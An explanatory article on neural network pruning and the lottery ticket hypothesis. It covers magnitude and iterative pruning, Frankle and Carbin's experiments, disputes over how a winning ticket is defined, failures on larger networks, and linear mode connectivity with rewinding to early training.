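# Why the lottery ticket effect in neural network pruning has no settled theory

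## What are network pruning and the lottery ticket effect?

Network pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually after training, to make the network smaller while keeping its accuracy. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, and a trained network can often lose nine-tenths of its connections with little loss of accuracy. The lottery ticket effect, reported in 2018, appears when researchers reset the connections that survive pruning to the random values they had before training. In some networks, these connections alone can then train to the accuracy of the full network. The same connections with new random values usually do worse. Researchers have reproduced the effect and proved theorems around it, but they do not agree on why it happens.

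### Weights, training and test accuracy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In the simplest design, it has layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that classifies images takes the brightness of the pixels as input and produces a score for each class.

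Nobody knows good values for the weights in advance, so a program draws each one at random, typically from a distribution centred on zero. This step is random initialization. Training then improves the weights with the help of a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random batch B of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

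θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L_B(θ_t)

Here θ_t is the list of weights after t steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Almost all optimizers in use today are variants of this rule (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training often runs for many epochs. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

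Many modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, has 61 million weights but was trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. Such networks contain a good deal of redundancy. *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), cites work in which 5% of a network's parameters were enough to predict the other 95%.

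### Removing weights

Pruning a network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write the pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′). W′ is the list of weights, and the mask M is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes a weight and a one keeps it. A network's density is the fraction of weights kept and its sparsity is the fraction removed, so a network with 10% density has 90% sparsity. The dense network is the original, unpruned network.

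Some methods remove single weights and others remove whole neurons. Removing a neuron deletes a row or column from a layer's weight matrix, and the smaller matrix runs faster on ordinary hardware. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, a small block of weights that slides across the picture. Removing single weights leaves a matrix of the same size with zeros scattered through it, and graphics processors gain little speed from the zeros. But it allows finer control, and can usually reduce the network to a much smaller fraction of its weights before accuracy suffers. The lottery ticket experiments of 2018 removed single weights.

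Pruning is only one way to compress a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. On current language models, quantization tends to do the least damage. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared the approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Removing half of the weights with a pruning method called Wanda left the model with 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. The best 4-bit quantization kept almost all of the knowledge score and 87% of the reasoning score. Whether compression causes little loss therefore depends on what is measured, and most of the lottery ticket literature measures the accuracy of image classifiers.

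### From Optimal Brain Damage to magnitude pruning

The hard part of pruning is choosing the weights to remove. An early and influential answer came in 1990 from Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They wanted to delete the weights whose loss would hurt least, and to estimate the harm without deleting each weight in turn and measuring. If each weight u_i changes by a small amount δu_i, the loss E changes by

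δE = Σ g_i δu_i + ½ Σ h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δu_i δu_j + higher-order terms

The g_i are the first derivatives of the loss. The h_ij are its second derivatives, which together form the Hessian matrix and describe how sharply the loss curves. At the end of training the loss is at a minimum, so the first derivatives are zero. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the higher-order terms and the cross terms between different weights. Deleting weight k means changing it by −u_k, and what is left of the formula is the weight's "saliency":

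s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2

A small weight can have a high saliency if the loss curves sharply in its direction. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, twice that of a weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 1. Le Cun and colleagues tried the formula on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten zip codes. They removed about 60% of the parameters, and after retraining the network performed almost as well as before. The predicted damage matched the actual damage only up to about 800 deletions, beyond which the neglected terms began to matter. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the cross terms back in. They reported that simpler methods often remove the wrong weights. They also pruned a network down to 1,560 weights and reported better accuracy on new data. For comparison, Sejnowski and Rosenberg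 had used 18,000 weights in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text.

Magnitude pruning ignores curvature and removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Le Cun and colleagues had called this a reasonable first strategy, though in their test it raised the loss faster than pruning by saliency did. It is attractive because sorting weights by size takes almost no time. By contrast, the full Hessian of a network with 2,600 parameters has nearly 7 million entries, and AlexNet's would have almost four thousand trillion. Blalock and colleagues trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Janowsky and credit *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) with reviving it.

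Han and colleagues trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, and continued training the remaining weights from the values they had reached, a step now called fine-tuning. They cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and the larger image classifier VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. Without fine-tuning, only about half of AlexNet's weights could be removed without reducing accuracy. A single round of pruning and fine-tuning shrank AlexNet by a factor of five, and several rounds shrank it by a factor of nine.

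### Why sparse networks seemed hard to train

Pruning a trained network reduces the compute needed to run it but not to train it, since the dense network has to be trained first. If nine-tenths of the weights can be removed after training, one might hope to leave them out from the start. Before 2018, most researchers doubted that this would work, and they had some evidence.

Han and colleagues advised against giving the surviving weights new random values. They argued that features in a trained network are "co-adapted", each tuned to the others, and that gradient descent does not recover a good solution once some layers are reinitialized. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) compared fine-tuning with training from scratch in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*. They removed filters from ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, cutting its parameters by 13.7%. After fine-tuning, the pruned network misclassified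 6.94% of test images, about the same as the dense network. The same small architecture trained from random weights misclassified 8.69%. The gap was much narrower for a version of VGG-16 with 64% of its parameters removed, at 6.60% error after fine-tuning and 6.88% from scratch. Li and colleagues suggested that networks of small capacity may simply be difficult to train. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) reports a similar result for ResNet-56, with 6.88% error after fine-tuning and 7.66% from scratch.

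Theory also suggested that extra weights help training. Hoefler and colleagues list proofs that gradient descent succeeds on heavily overparameterized shallow networks, because the extra weights make the loss nearly bowl-shaped and so easier to optimize. It also seemed intuitive that a network might need more weights to learn a task than to perform it. Jonathan Frankle later explained this intuition in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Do Neural Networks Really Need to Be So Big?* (2021) by comparing it to calculus, which takes more effort to learn for the first time than to remember afterwards.

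The evidence did not fully support this consensus. In October 2018, *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* reported that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with whole filters removed almost always reached higher accuracy on ImageNet when trained from scratch than when fine-tuned. One exception was a very small VGG trained very briefly, which caught up with longer training. So the gap that Li and colleagues measured is not a fixed property of smaller networks. However, *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) still describes training from scratch as a hard problem for highly sparse networks with individual weights removed.

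### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle, then a PhD student at MIT, and his adviser Michael Carbin took up the question in 2018. They kept magnitude pruning as the way to choose a mask but changed what happens to the surviving weights. Han and colleagues had left those weights at their trained values. Frankle and Carbin put them back to where they had started. The procedure, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), runs as follows:

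1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and store a copy. Start with a mask of all ones.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Among the weights that the mask still keeps, find the 20% with the smallest absolute values and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Return every remaining weight to its own value in θ₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as sparse as desired.

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so the density after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. About 51% of the weights remain after three rounds, 21% after seven, and 3.5% after fifteen. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every round includes a complete training run. A mask at 3.5% density requires fifteen of these runs before anyone can train the sparse network itself.

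Step 4 could also wait until the end, so that each round starts from the previous round's trained weights and the weights are reset to θ₀ only once. Frankle and Carbin tried both versions and chose to reset after every round because this preserved accuracy down to smaller network sizes.

### The 2018 experiments

Frankle and Carbin first tested LeNet-300-100, a small network with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights. They pruned the small output layer at half the usual rate, so the densities in their results are slightly above the powers of 0.8. They measured how fast a network learned by the training step at which its loss on a separate validation set was lowest. Early stopping would end training at this step, because the network then begins to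 fit accidents of the training data.

Pruned networks that started from their original weights learned faster than the dense network. The lead was modest with 51% of their weights remaining, but at 21% early stopping came 38% sooner. Test accuracy also rose, by a little over 0.3 percentage points at 13.5%. Both advantages shrank with further pruning, and at 3.6%, or roughly 9,500 weights, the pruned network only matched the dense one. The faster learning means fewer training steps, but on ordinary hardware a step with scattered zeros takes about as long as a dense one.

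In the crucial control experiment, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks that IMP had found, drew new random weights from the original distribution and trained again. At 21% density, these reinitialized networks took 2.51 times as long to reach their lowest validation loss as networks with the same masks and their original weights, and they ended half a percentage point less accurate. Half a point is substantial on this task because the dense LeNet-300-100 that Han and colleagues trained misclassified only 1.64% of the digits. The reinitialized networks began to fall below the dense network's accuracy at about 21% density, while those with their original weights did not until 2.9%.

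Frankle and Carbin called the successful combination of mask and starting weights a winning ticket, because its connections had won a lottery at initialization. They conjectured that dense, randomly initialized networks in general contain winning tickets, and named this the lottery ticket hypothesis. In MIT News' *Smarter training of neural networks* (2019), Carbin compared a large network to a big bag of lottery tickets, only a few of which will make the buyer rich. Frankle and Carbin's paper was one of two to win a best-paper award at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, out of about 1,600 submissions.

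The next experiments trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, have two, four and six convolutional layers. The gains were larger than on MNIST.

| Network | Largest speed-up in learning | Density | Largest gain in test accuracy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times | 8.8% | 3.4 points | 4.6% |
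| Conv-4 | 3.5 times | 9.2% | 3.5 points | 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times | 15.1% | 3.3 points | 26.4% |

All three stayed above the dense network's average accuracy until only about 2% of their weights remained. As before, networks restarted with fresh random weights learned more slowly as pruning went on and lost accuracy sooner than the winning tickets. But this control was less clear-cut here, because at moderate densities the reinitialized Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept their accuracy or even improved on it. Some of the benefit of lightly pruning these networks therefore doesn't depend on the starting weights, and the evidence for lucky initial values comes mainly from the sparser networks.

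Because IMP takes so much computation, Frankle and Carbin also tested one-shot pruning, which trains LeNet once, removes all the unwanted weights together and resets the rest to their starting values. This also produced winning tickets, so the effect does not depend on repeated pruning. The one-shot tickets learned faster than the dense network at densities between 67.5% and 17.6%, and were more accurate between 95% and about 5%. Tickets from IMP learned faster still and were more accurate at small sizes.

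*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the control on networks that learn a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Winning tickets again did better than the same masks with new weights, and better than the original weights with a shuffled mask. However, Frankle reports in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) that resetting the weights to their initial values no longer suffices on larger networks, where they have to go back to values from early in training.

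### A mask from the future

IMP chooses which weights to keep by their sizes after training, then resets them to the random values they had before training. The sparse network therefore keeps nothing from the earlier runs except the list of which connections exist. Strangely, that list still lets it learn faster than the dense network and, down to a few per cent density, at least as accurately.

When Frankle and Carbin trained a dense LeNet, the weights that would end up in the winning ticket moved further than the others. This counts against the explanation that those weights started near their final values and needed little training. Large starting weights are not enough either. In most layers, the weights that survived IMP tended to start larger than those it removed, but when Frankle and Carbin pruned the smallest weights before any training, the result was worse than an IMP mask with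 fresh random weights. Drawing new values from the winning ticket's own distribution of starting weights helped very little.

The mask is therefore useful mostly with one particular set of random initial weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) still list its failure to carry over to other initial weights as a basic limitation, and they reduce the drop in performance only by rearranging the mask to suit the new weights. Somehow a mask computed from a trained network works with that network's initial weights, and works much better with them than with others drawn from the same distribution.

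## What exactly does the lottery ticket hypothesis claim?

Frankle and Carbin put the lottery ticket hypothesis into symbols. Draw the initial weights θ₀ of a dense network f(x; θ) at random and train the network with SGD. It reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j, with test accuracy a. Then apply a fixed mask m to the same initial weights and train the sparse network from m ⊙ θ₀ on the same training set. This network reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask m for which

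j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network. In words, the sparse network learns at least as fast, ends up at least as accurate and has far fewer weights.

The statement is imprecise because all four measured quantities vary from one training run to the next and the sign ≪ has no agreed cut-off. Anyone who tests the hypothesis has to choose a source of initial weights, a size limit, a tolerance for accuracy and a training recipe, and researchers who chose differently have reached opposite conclusions about the same network.

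### Initial weights and data order

Under the hypothesis, each random draw of initial weights has some mask that suits it, but different draws may need different masks. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many draws must contain a winning ticket. Frankle and Carbin wrote about dense networks in general, but their averages for LeNet and the small convolutional networks come from five trials each.

Later work also extended "initial" weights to include pre-trained ones. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model with 110 million weights that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They used these pre-trained weights as θ₀ and found winning tickets for all eleven tasks they tried, keeping between 10% and 60% of the weights. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a ticket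 with 30% of the weights scored 82.6%, compared with 82.4% for the full model. The same mask with random weights scored 61.0%. But this control compares a trained starting point with an untrained one, so it is not evidence that some random initial weights are better starting points than others.

SGD noise raises a similar problem, because a mask could work for only one order of the training data or for any order, which would be a much stronger result. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues ran each round of IMP with fresh noise, so their tickets do not rely on replaying one data order. But the noise affects which ticket IMP finds. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020), Grosse and Backes kept the initial weights fixed and still got a different winning ticket from each training run. This is compatible with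 the hypothesis, which requires only one ticket, but it means that the initial weights do not determine a unique winning subnetwork.

### How few weights?

Without a limit on the ticket's size, the hypothesis is true of every network, because a mask of all ones leaves the dense network unchanged. Removing only a few weights is not much more interesting. Frankle and Carbin's tickets often had less than 10–20% of the original weights, but *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group* (2023) notes that a winning ticket has no strict size limit.

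Random masks provide a more useful cut-off. Frankle and colleagues call a sparsity trivial if networks with randomly chosen masks also train to the dense network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random masks matched that accuracy whenever more than 80% of the weights remained in ResNet-20, a small residual network with 274,000 weights. In VGG-16, which has over fifty times as many, they matched it down to 16.8%. A matching subnetwork with 20% of the weights would therefore be trivial in VGG-16 but not in ResNet-20. IMP with rewinding to early training produced matching subnetworks with as few as 13.4% of the weights in ResNet-20 and 1.2% in VGG-16. A theory of why IMP masks are special has to explain the densities at which they match and random masks don't.

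This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction from 2018. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* reported that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train to full accuracy from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this but found that the original values mattered after further pruning, and they found winning tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights remaining.

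Even with a size limit, the existence of a good mask is a weak claim, because there are so many masks. For LeNet-300-100, the number of possible masks at 3.6% density has almost 18,000 digits. One of them could work well without anyone being able to find it. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) tested whether pruning methods could find good masks on small problems with known sparse solutions. In the simplest problem, the network only has to replace negative numbers with zero, and one neuron per layer is enough. Even a fairly small random network almost certainly contains such a path. None of the tested methods for pruning at initialization found the sparsest solution. Fischer and Burkholz concluded that the limits on sparsity probably come from the search algorithms and not from the networks.

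### How close an accuracy?

Taken literally, the condition a′ ≥ a is too strict, because two equally good networks will differ slightly by chance. Most researchers therefore allow a margin, but its size varies. Frankle and colleagues accepted a drop of less than 0.2 percentage points, while *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (2021) suggests 1% as a possible margin. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026), which prunes a language model for Bengali, still uses the literal condition.

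Whether a subnetwork counts as a winning ticket can depend on how large an accuracy gap the definition allows. In 2018, Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19 at a low learning rate and found subnetworks whose accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the dense network's down to 3.5% density. They did not count these as winning tickets because the accuracy was not equal, but the subnetworks would have qualified under a definition that allowed a gap of one percentage point.

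Chen and colleagues allowed a gap of one standard deviation, the typical spread between repeated runs. Their main text uses the standard deviation of the subnetwork's scores, but a note to their results uses the full model's. The difference matters for four of the eleven tasks. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, the full model scored 54.5 ± 0.4 and the subnetwork scored 53.8 ± 0.9. The gap of 0.7 is within the subnetwork's standard deviation but outside the full model's.

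*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first describes winning tickets as performing even better than the original network, and later as reaching similar accuracy. It also lists the lack of an agreed experimental setting among the field's open problems.

### Trainable by what procedure?

Chen and colleagues wrote the training procedure into their definition. A subnetwork with mask m and weights θ is matching if

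ε(A_t(f(x; m ⊙ θ))) ≥ ε(A_t(f(x; θ₀)))

A_t stands for t steps of a particular training algorithm, with its settings, on a particular task. The function ε gives the trained network's score on that task. The subnetwork is a winning ticket if θ also equals θ₀. On this definition, trainability is a property of the combination of mask, weights, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and data, rather than of the network alone.

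The learning rate alone can make a clear difference. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021), Ma, Yuan and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 subnetwork, with 8.6% of the weights, from the same initial values at several learning rates. Accuracy was 87.5% at a rate of 0.001, 89.7% at 0.005 and 87.9% at 0.05. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, IMP found no winning tickets in VGG-19 at a rate of 0.1, but found them when the rate rose from zero to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps, a technique called warmup.

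Whether a ticket works also depends on the task, although some tickets work on data other than the data that produced them. Most of the masks Chen and colleagues found for one language task did not work on others. The exception came from guessing hidden words, the task on which Google originally trained BERT. That mask kept 30% of the weights and worked across tasks. For images, Facebook AI's *Understanding the generalization of lottery tickets in neural networks* reports that winning tickets also worked on related datasets.

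### ResNet-20 at two learning rates

The recipe also determines how well the dense network performs, so it can change the standard a ticket has to meet. Frankle and colleagues' results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 show this for sparse networks that all started from step 0 rather than a later step.

| Learning rate | Density | Dense network | IMP mask, original weights | IMP mask, new weights | Random mask |
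|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| 0.03 with warmup | 8.6% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the sparse network matches the dense one and easily beats both controls, so it is a winning ticket. But the standard learning rate for ResNet-20 is 0.1, and the dense network trained at that rate reaches 91.7%, which is 2.7 points more than the ticket. Running IMP at the higher rate does not help, since the subnetwork it finds does no better than the controls even with twice as many weights.

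The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who hopes to train a sparse network instead of a dense one should compare the ticket with the best dense network, and the ticket fails that comparison. For explaining why the original weights matter, the relevant comparison is between the ticket's 89.0% and the 84.7% that the same mask reached with new weights. That 4.3-point gap needs an explanation regardless of how well the dense network does at another learning rate.

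Frankle and Carbin had reported the problem in 2018, though they mistakenly called this network ResNet-18. Their best tickets reached 89.5% accuracy at the low learning rate, while the dense network reached 90.5% at the high rate. With warmup to a rate of 0.03, they found a ticket that also reached 90.5%. Those runs lasted 30,000 steps, however, and by 2020 the dense network was reaching 91.7% after 63,000 steps, which is higher than the 2018 ticket's accuracy.

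### A stricter definition

Ma and colleagues argued that small learning rates and short training were the main reasons for the conflicting results. Both weaken the dense network and so make it easier to match. They proposed five conditions:

1. The sparsity is non-trivial and training is long enough. They put the practical minimum at about 60% sparsity, since hardware gains little speed below that.
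2. A small dense network, with the same depth and the same number of weights as the ticket, is clearly less accurate.
3. The ticket at its best learning rate clearly beats the same mask with new random weights at any learning rate.
4. At some learning rate, the ticket matches the dense network trained at that same rate.
5. At some learning rate, the ticket matches the dense network trained with a good recipe.

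A match means a drop of at most 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 1.5 points on ImageNet. A subnetwork that meets all five conditions is a "jackpot" ticket, and one that meets only the first four is a "secondary prize". Ma and colleagues tested several ResNets, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v1, a compact network for mobile devices. They found secondary prizes in most networks on the small datasets, none on Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet, and no clear jackpot on any dataset. The closest to a jackpot was a ticket that kept about 17% of MobileNet-v1's weights on CIFAR-10. It scored about 0.5 points below the dense network and about 0.5 points above the control.

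The fifth condition improves the definition because a ticket can no longer qualify as a jackpot just by matching a poorly trained baseline. It therefore excludes the ResNet-20 ticket at a rate of 0.01, which matches its own baseline but not the best one.

The evidence that winning tickets depend on short training is less convincing. For ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 8.6% density, Ma and colleagues compared about 78 epochs of training, as in the 2018 paper, with 160. The longer training raised the dense network's accuracy from 88.0% to 89.6%, but the ticket's only from 87.1% to 87.4%. They concluded that the winning ticket disappears with sufficient training. However, the ticket was already 0.9 points behind after the shorter training, which is outside their own 0.5-point margin for a match. Later in the paper, they also count ResNet-20 at this learning rate and density as a secondary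 prize, which requires a match.

In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, the ticket matched the dense network at a learning rate of 0.01 after 63,000 steps with batches of 128 images, or about 160 epochs. So a ticket can match even when training is not short. Ma and colleagues used the same network, learning rate, density and number of epochs, but got 90.3% for the dense network and 89.4% for the ticket, which is not a match by their standard. One difference is that they used batches of 64 and so took twice as many steps. Apparently, the learning rate and number of epochs do not determine on their own whether a ticket matches.

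The 0.5-point margin is also a convention, and the MobileNet result is right at that margin. Nor does a "good recipe" have a fixed meaning. The best dense ResNet-20 accuracy rose from 90.5% in 2018 to 91.7% in 2020 and 92.4% in Ma and colleagues' experiments, so any jackpot could stop qualifying as one when someone trains the dense network better.

Networks of a certain size are also more likely to meet the conditions. In an appendix to *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma and colleagues suggest that a very small network has no spare capacity, so its subnetworks cannot match it, while a very large one has so much that new random weights do as well as the original ones. If so, jackpots should appear only in networks between these extremes, and would depend partly on how well the network's size fits the dataset.

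### Five claims under one name

Ma and colleagues looked only at masks from IMP and one-shot magnitude pruning, so their failure to find a jackpot does not prove that none exists. They think one probably does in a network of suitable size. *Rare Gems* (2022) introduces a different search method, GEM-MINER, and reports that it finds lottery tickets at initialization, including in ResNet-20. Below 5% density, GEM-MINER's subnetworks were over 20% more accurate than the controls. A network may therefore contain lottery tickets that IMP does not find.

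Researchers use the name "lottery ticket hypothesis" for at least five claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Existence | A random dense network contains a sparse subnetwork that can train from its initial weights to the dense network's accuracy |
| Success of IMP | IMP finds such a subnetwork |
| Early training | A sparse subnetwork can do this from the weights at some early training step |
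| Strong version | A random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with no weight training |
| Conjecture | Dense training succeeds because SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork |

If IMP finds a winning ticket at initialization, then one exists, but one may also exist when IMP fails to find it. Fischer and Burkholz's experiments illustrate such failures for other search methods.

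The claim that a winning ticket exists early in training is weaker than the claim that one exists at initialization. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) states that if the dense network reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, then there is a step k, much smaller than T*, and a sparse mask m such that m ⊙ W_k reaches at least a* in at most T* − k further steps. Here W_k denotes the dense network's weights after k steps. Setting k to zero gives the original hypothesis, so a ticket at initialization also satisfies this version. But a ticket at step k does not imply one at step 0, because the first k steps of dense training may provide something that the random weights lack. For this reason, some papers, including *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019), use "winning ticket" only when k is zero and "matching subnetwork" otherwise.

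A subnetwork that is already accurate needs no training steps, so the strong version implies the existence claim, but only if the subnetwork matches its own trained dense network and is sparse enough. Often it fails one of these conditions. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes the best-known example, a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that equals a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network, on ImageNet. Fischer and Burkholz report that strong tickets which do compete with their own trained dense network keep at least half of its weights. In VGG-16, random masks of that size already train to full accuracy. The existence claim does not imply the strong version either, because a subnetwork that trains well may be useless before training.

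None of the other four claims implies the conjecture, which Frankle and Carbin called untested. The forum post *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that good subnetworks can exist at initialization without SGD finding them or concentrating on them. A dense network might reach its accuracy by using all its weights, even if a tenth of them could have reached the same accuracy alone. The conjecture also doesn't strictly imply the existence claim, because a subnetwork inside a dense network receives gradients that depend on all the other weights, and it might not train without those weights. The implication holds only if "well-initialized" already means able to train in isolation.

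The hypothesis and the conjecture are easy to confuse. LessWrong's wiki entry *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claim that networks get most of their performance from subnetworks already present at initialization, which is much closer to the conjecture. Frankle and Carbin's experiments trained sparse subnetworks in isolation, so they did not test whether a dense network relies on such a subnetwork.

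## When does the effect appear, and when does it fail?

Frankle and Carbin found their winning tickets in small networks that classified small images. By early 2019, two other groups had tried the experiment on larger networks with standard training recipes, and it had failed. Frankle and colleagues then found matching subnetworks in larger networks a short way into training, but not at the start. These subnetworks appear at about the point where training stops being sensitive to SGD noise. Researchers don't yet know whether the loss of sensitivity causes the matching. There is less evidence about language models, and much of it concerns a different kind of subnetwork.

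### Failures on larger networks

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at the standard learning rate of 0.1. With 95% of the weights removed in one shot, VGG-16 reached 93.18% accuracy from its original initial weights and 93.05% from new random ones. ResNet-50 reached 88.75% and 88.59%, nearly five points below the dense network. For both networks, the gap between original and random weights is within the normal spread between runs, so the original values gave no measurable advantage. They did help at a rate of 0.01, in line with the effect of the training recipe described above. When the paper repeated the comparison with whole filters removed, the original values made no difference at either rate.

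In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried two larger tasks, ImageNet with ResNet-50 and English-to-German translation with a Transformer, the type of network that most language models now use. They took masks at sparsities from 50% to 98%, returned the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. For the Transformer, they used five masks at each sparsity and ran the training five times with each mask. These networks never matched the pruned networks the masks came from, and the gap grew with sparsity. Networks given new random weights also fell short, even with twice as many training steps.

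Gale and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 gradually during a somewhat longer training run. The resulting network kept 20% of its weights and reached 76.52% accuracy on ImageNet, only 0.17 points below the dense network. So a sparse ResNet-50 has enough capacity for ImageNet, and the difficulty is in training one that is sparse from the start.

Gale and colleagues thought the size of the models and the complexity of the tasks probably explained the failure. But their masks came from gradual pruning within a single run, in which removed weights could return, rather than from IMP, so the procedure could have been at fault. Frankle and colleagues removed most of this doubt in 2020 by pruning fully trained networks and resetting the weights to step 0. Their sparse ResNet-50 reached 73.7% on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the dense network. The same mask with new weights reached 73.4%, and a random mask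 reached 73.1%.

### Training two copies of one network

Frankle and colleagues suspected that sparse networks are especially sensitive to SGD noise early in training, when a high learning rate can turn one unlucky batch into a large misstep. To measure this sensitivity they developed instability analysis:

1. Train a network for k steps and save its weights W_k.
2. Make two copies of W_k and train each to the end with different SGD noise, meaning a different order of the data and different random alterations of the images. Call the results W¹ and W².
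3. Mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions, αW¹ + (1 − α)W², for 30 values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of each mixture.
4. Subtract the average error of the two copies from the highest error found along the way.

As a formula, with E for the error,

instability = max_α E(αW¹ + (1 − α)W²) − ½[E(W¹) + E(W²)]

The instability is the height of the error barrier on the straight line between the two copies. Suppose both copies misclassify 8% of the test images. If the worst mixture misclassifies 9%, the instability is 1 point. If the worst mixture is no better than guessing among ten classes, it misclassifies 90%, and the instability is 82 points. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable at step k if the instability is below 2 points. The two copies then have linear mode connectivity, and SGD noise after step k no longer affects which low-error region training reaches.

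A straight line is a demanding test, since earlier work had found that curved paths of nearly constant error connect separately trained networks even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. Two networks can also compute the same thing and still have a barrier between them, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged but moves its weights a long way. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents a method for aligning networks with different initial weights so that they can be meaningfully averaged. Instability analysis instead starts both copies from the same weights, without realigning them, and measures whether noise alone can separate them.

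Among the dense networks, only LeNet was stable from step 0. Its error rose by less than a percentage point between the two copies, while in all the larger networks it rose to the level of random guessing. But the larger networks became stable early in training: ResNet-20 after 3% of it, VGG-16 after about 1.5%, ResNet-50 after 20%, and Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, after 16%.

Copies made later also have fewer steps in which to drift apart, and that alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, regardless of k. The instability did not change, so it depends on the state of the network at step k.

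### Rewinding to an early step

Frankle and colleagues then applied the same test to pruned networks. The last column below shows how far accuracy falls below the dense network's when the surviving weights are reset to their values at step 0.

| Network | Dense network stable from | Pruned network stable from | Shortfall from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | step 0 | step 0 | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | step 500 | 3.2 points |
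| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | epoch 5 | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | epoch 6 | 2.4 points |

The pruned networks are very sparse, with 16.8% of the weights left in ResNet-20 and 1.5% in VGG-16. Only LeNet is stable at step 0, and no other network matches the full network's accuracy when trained from there.

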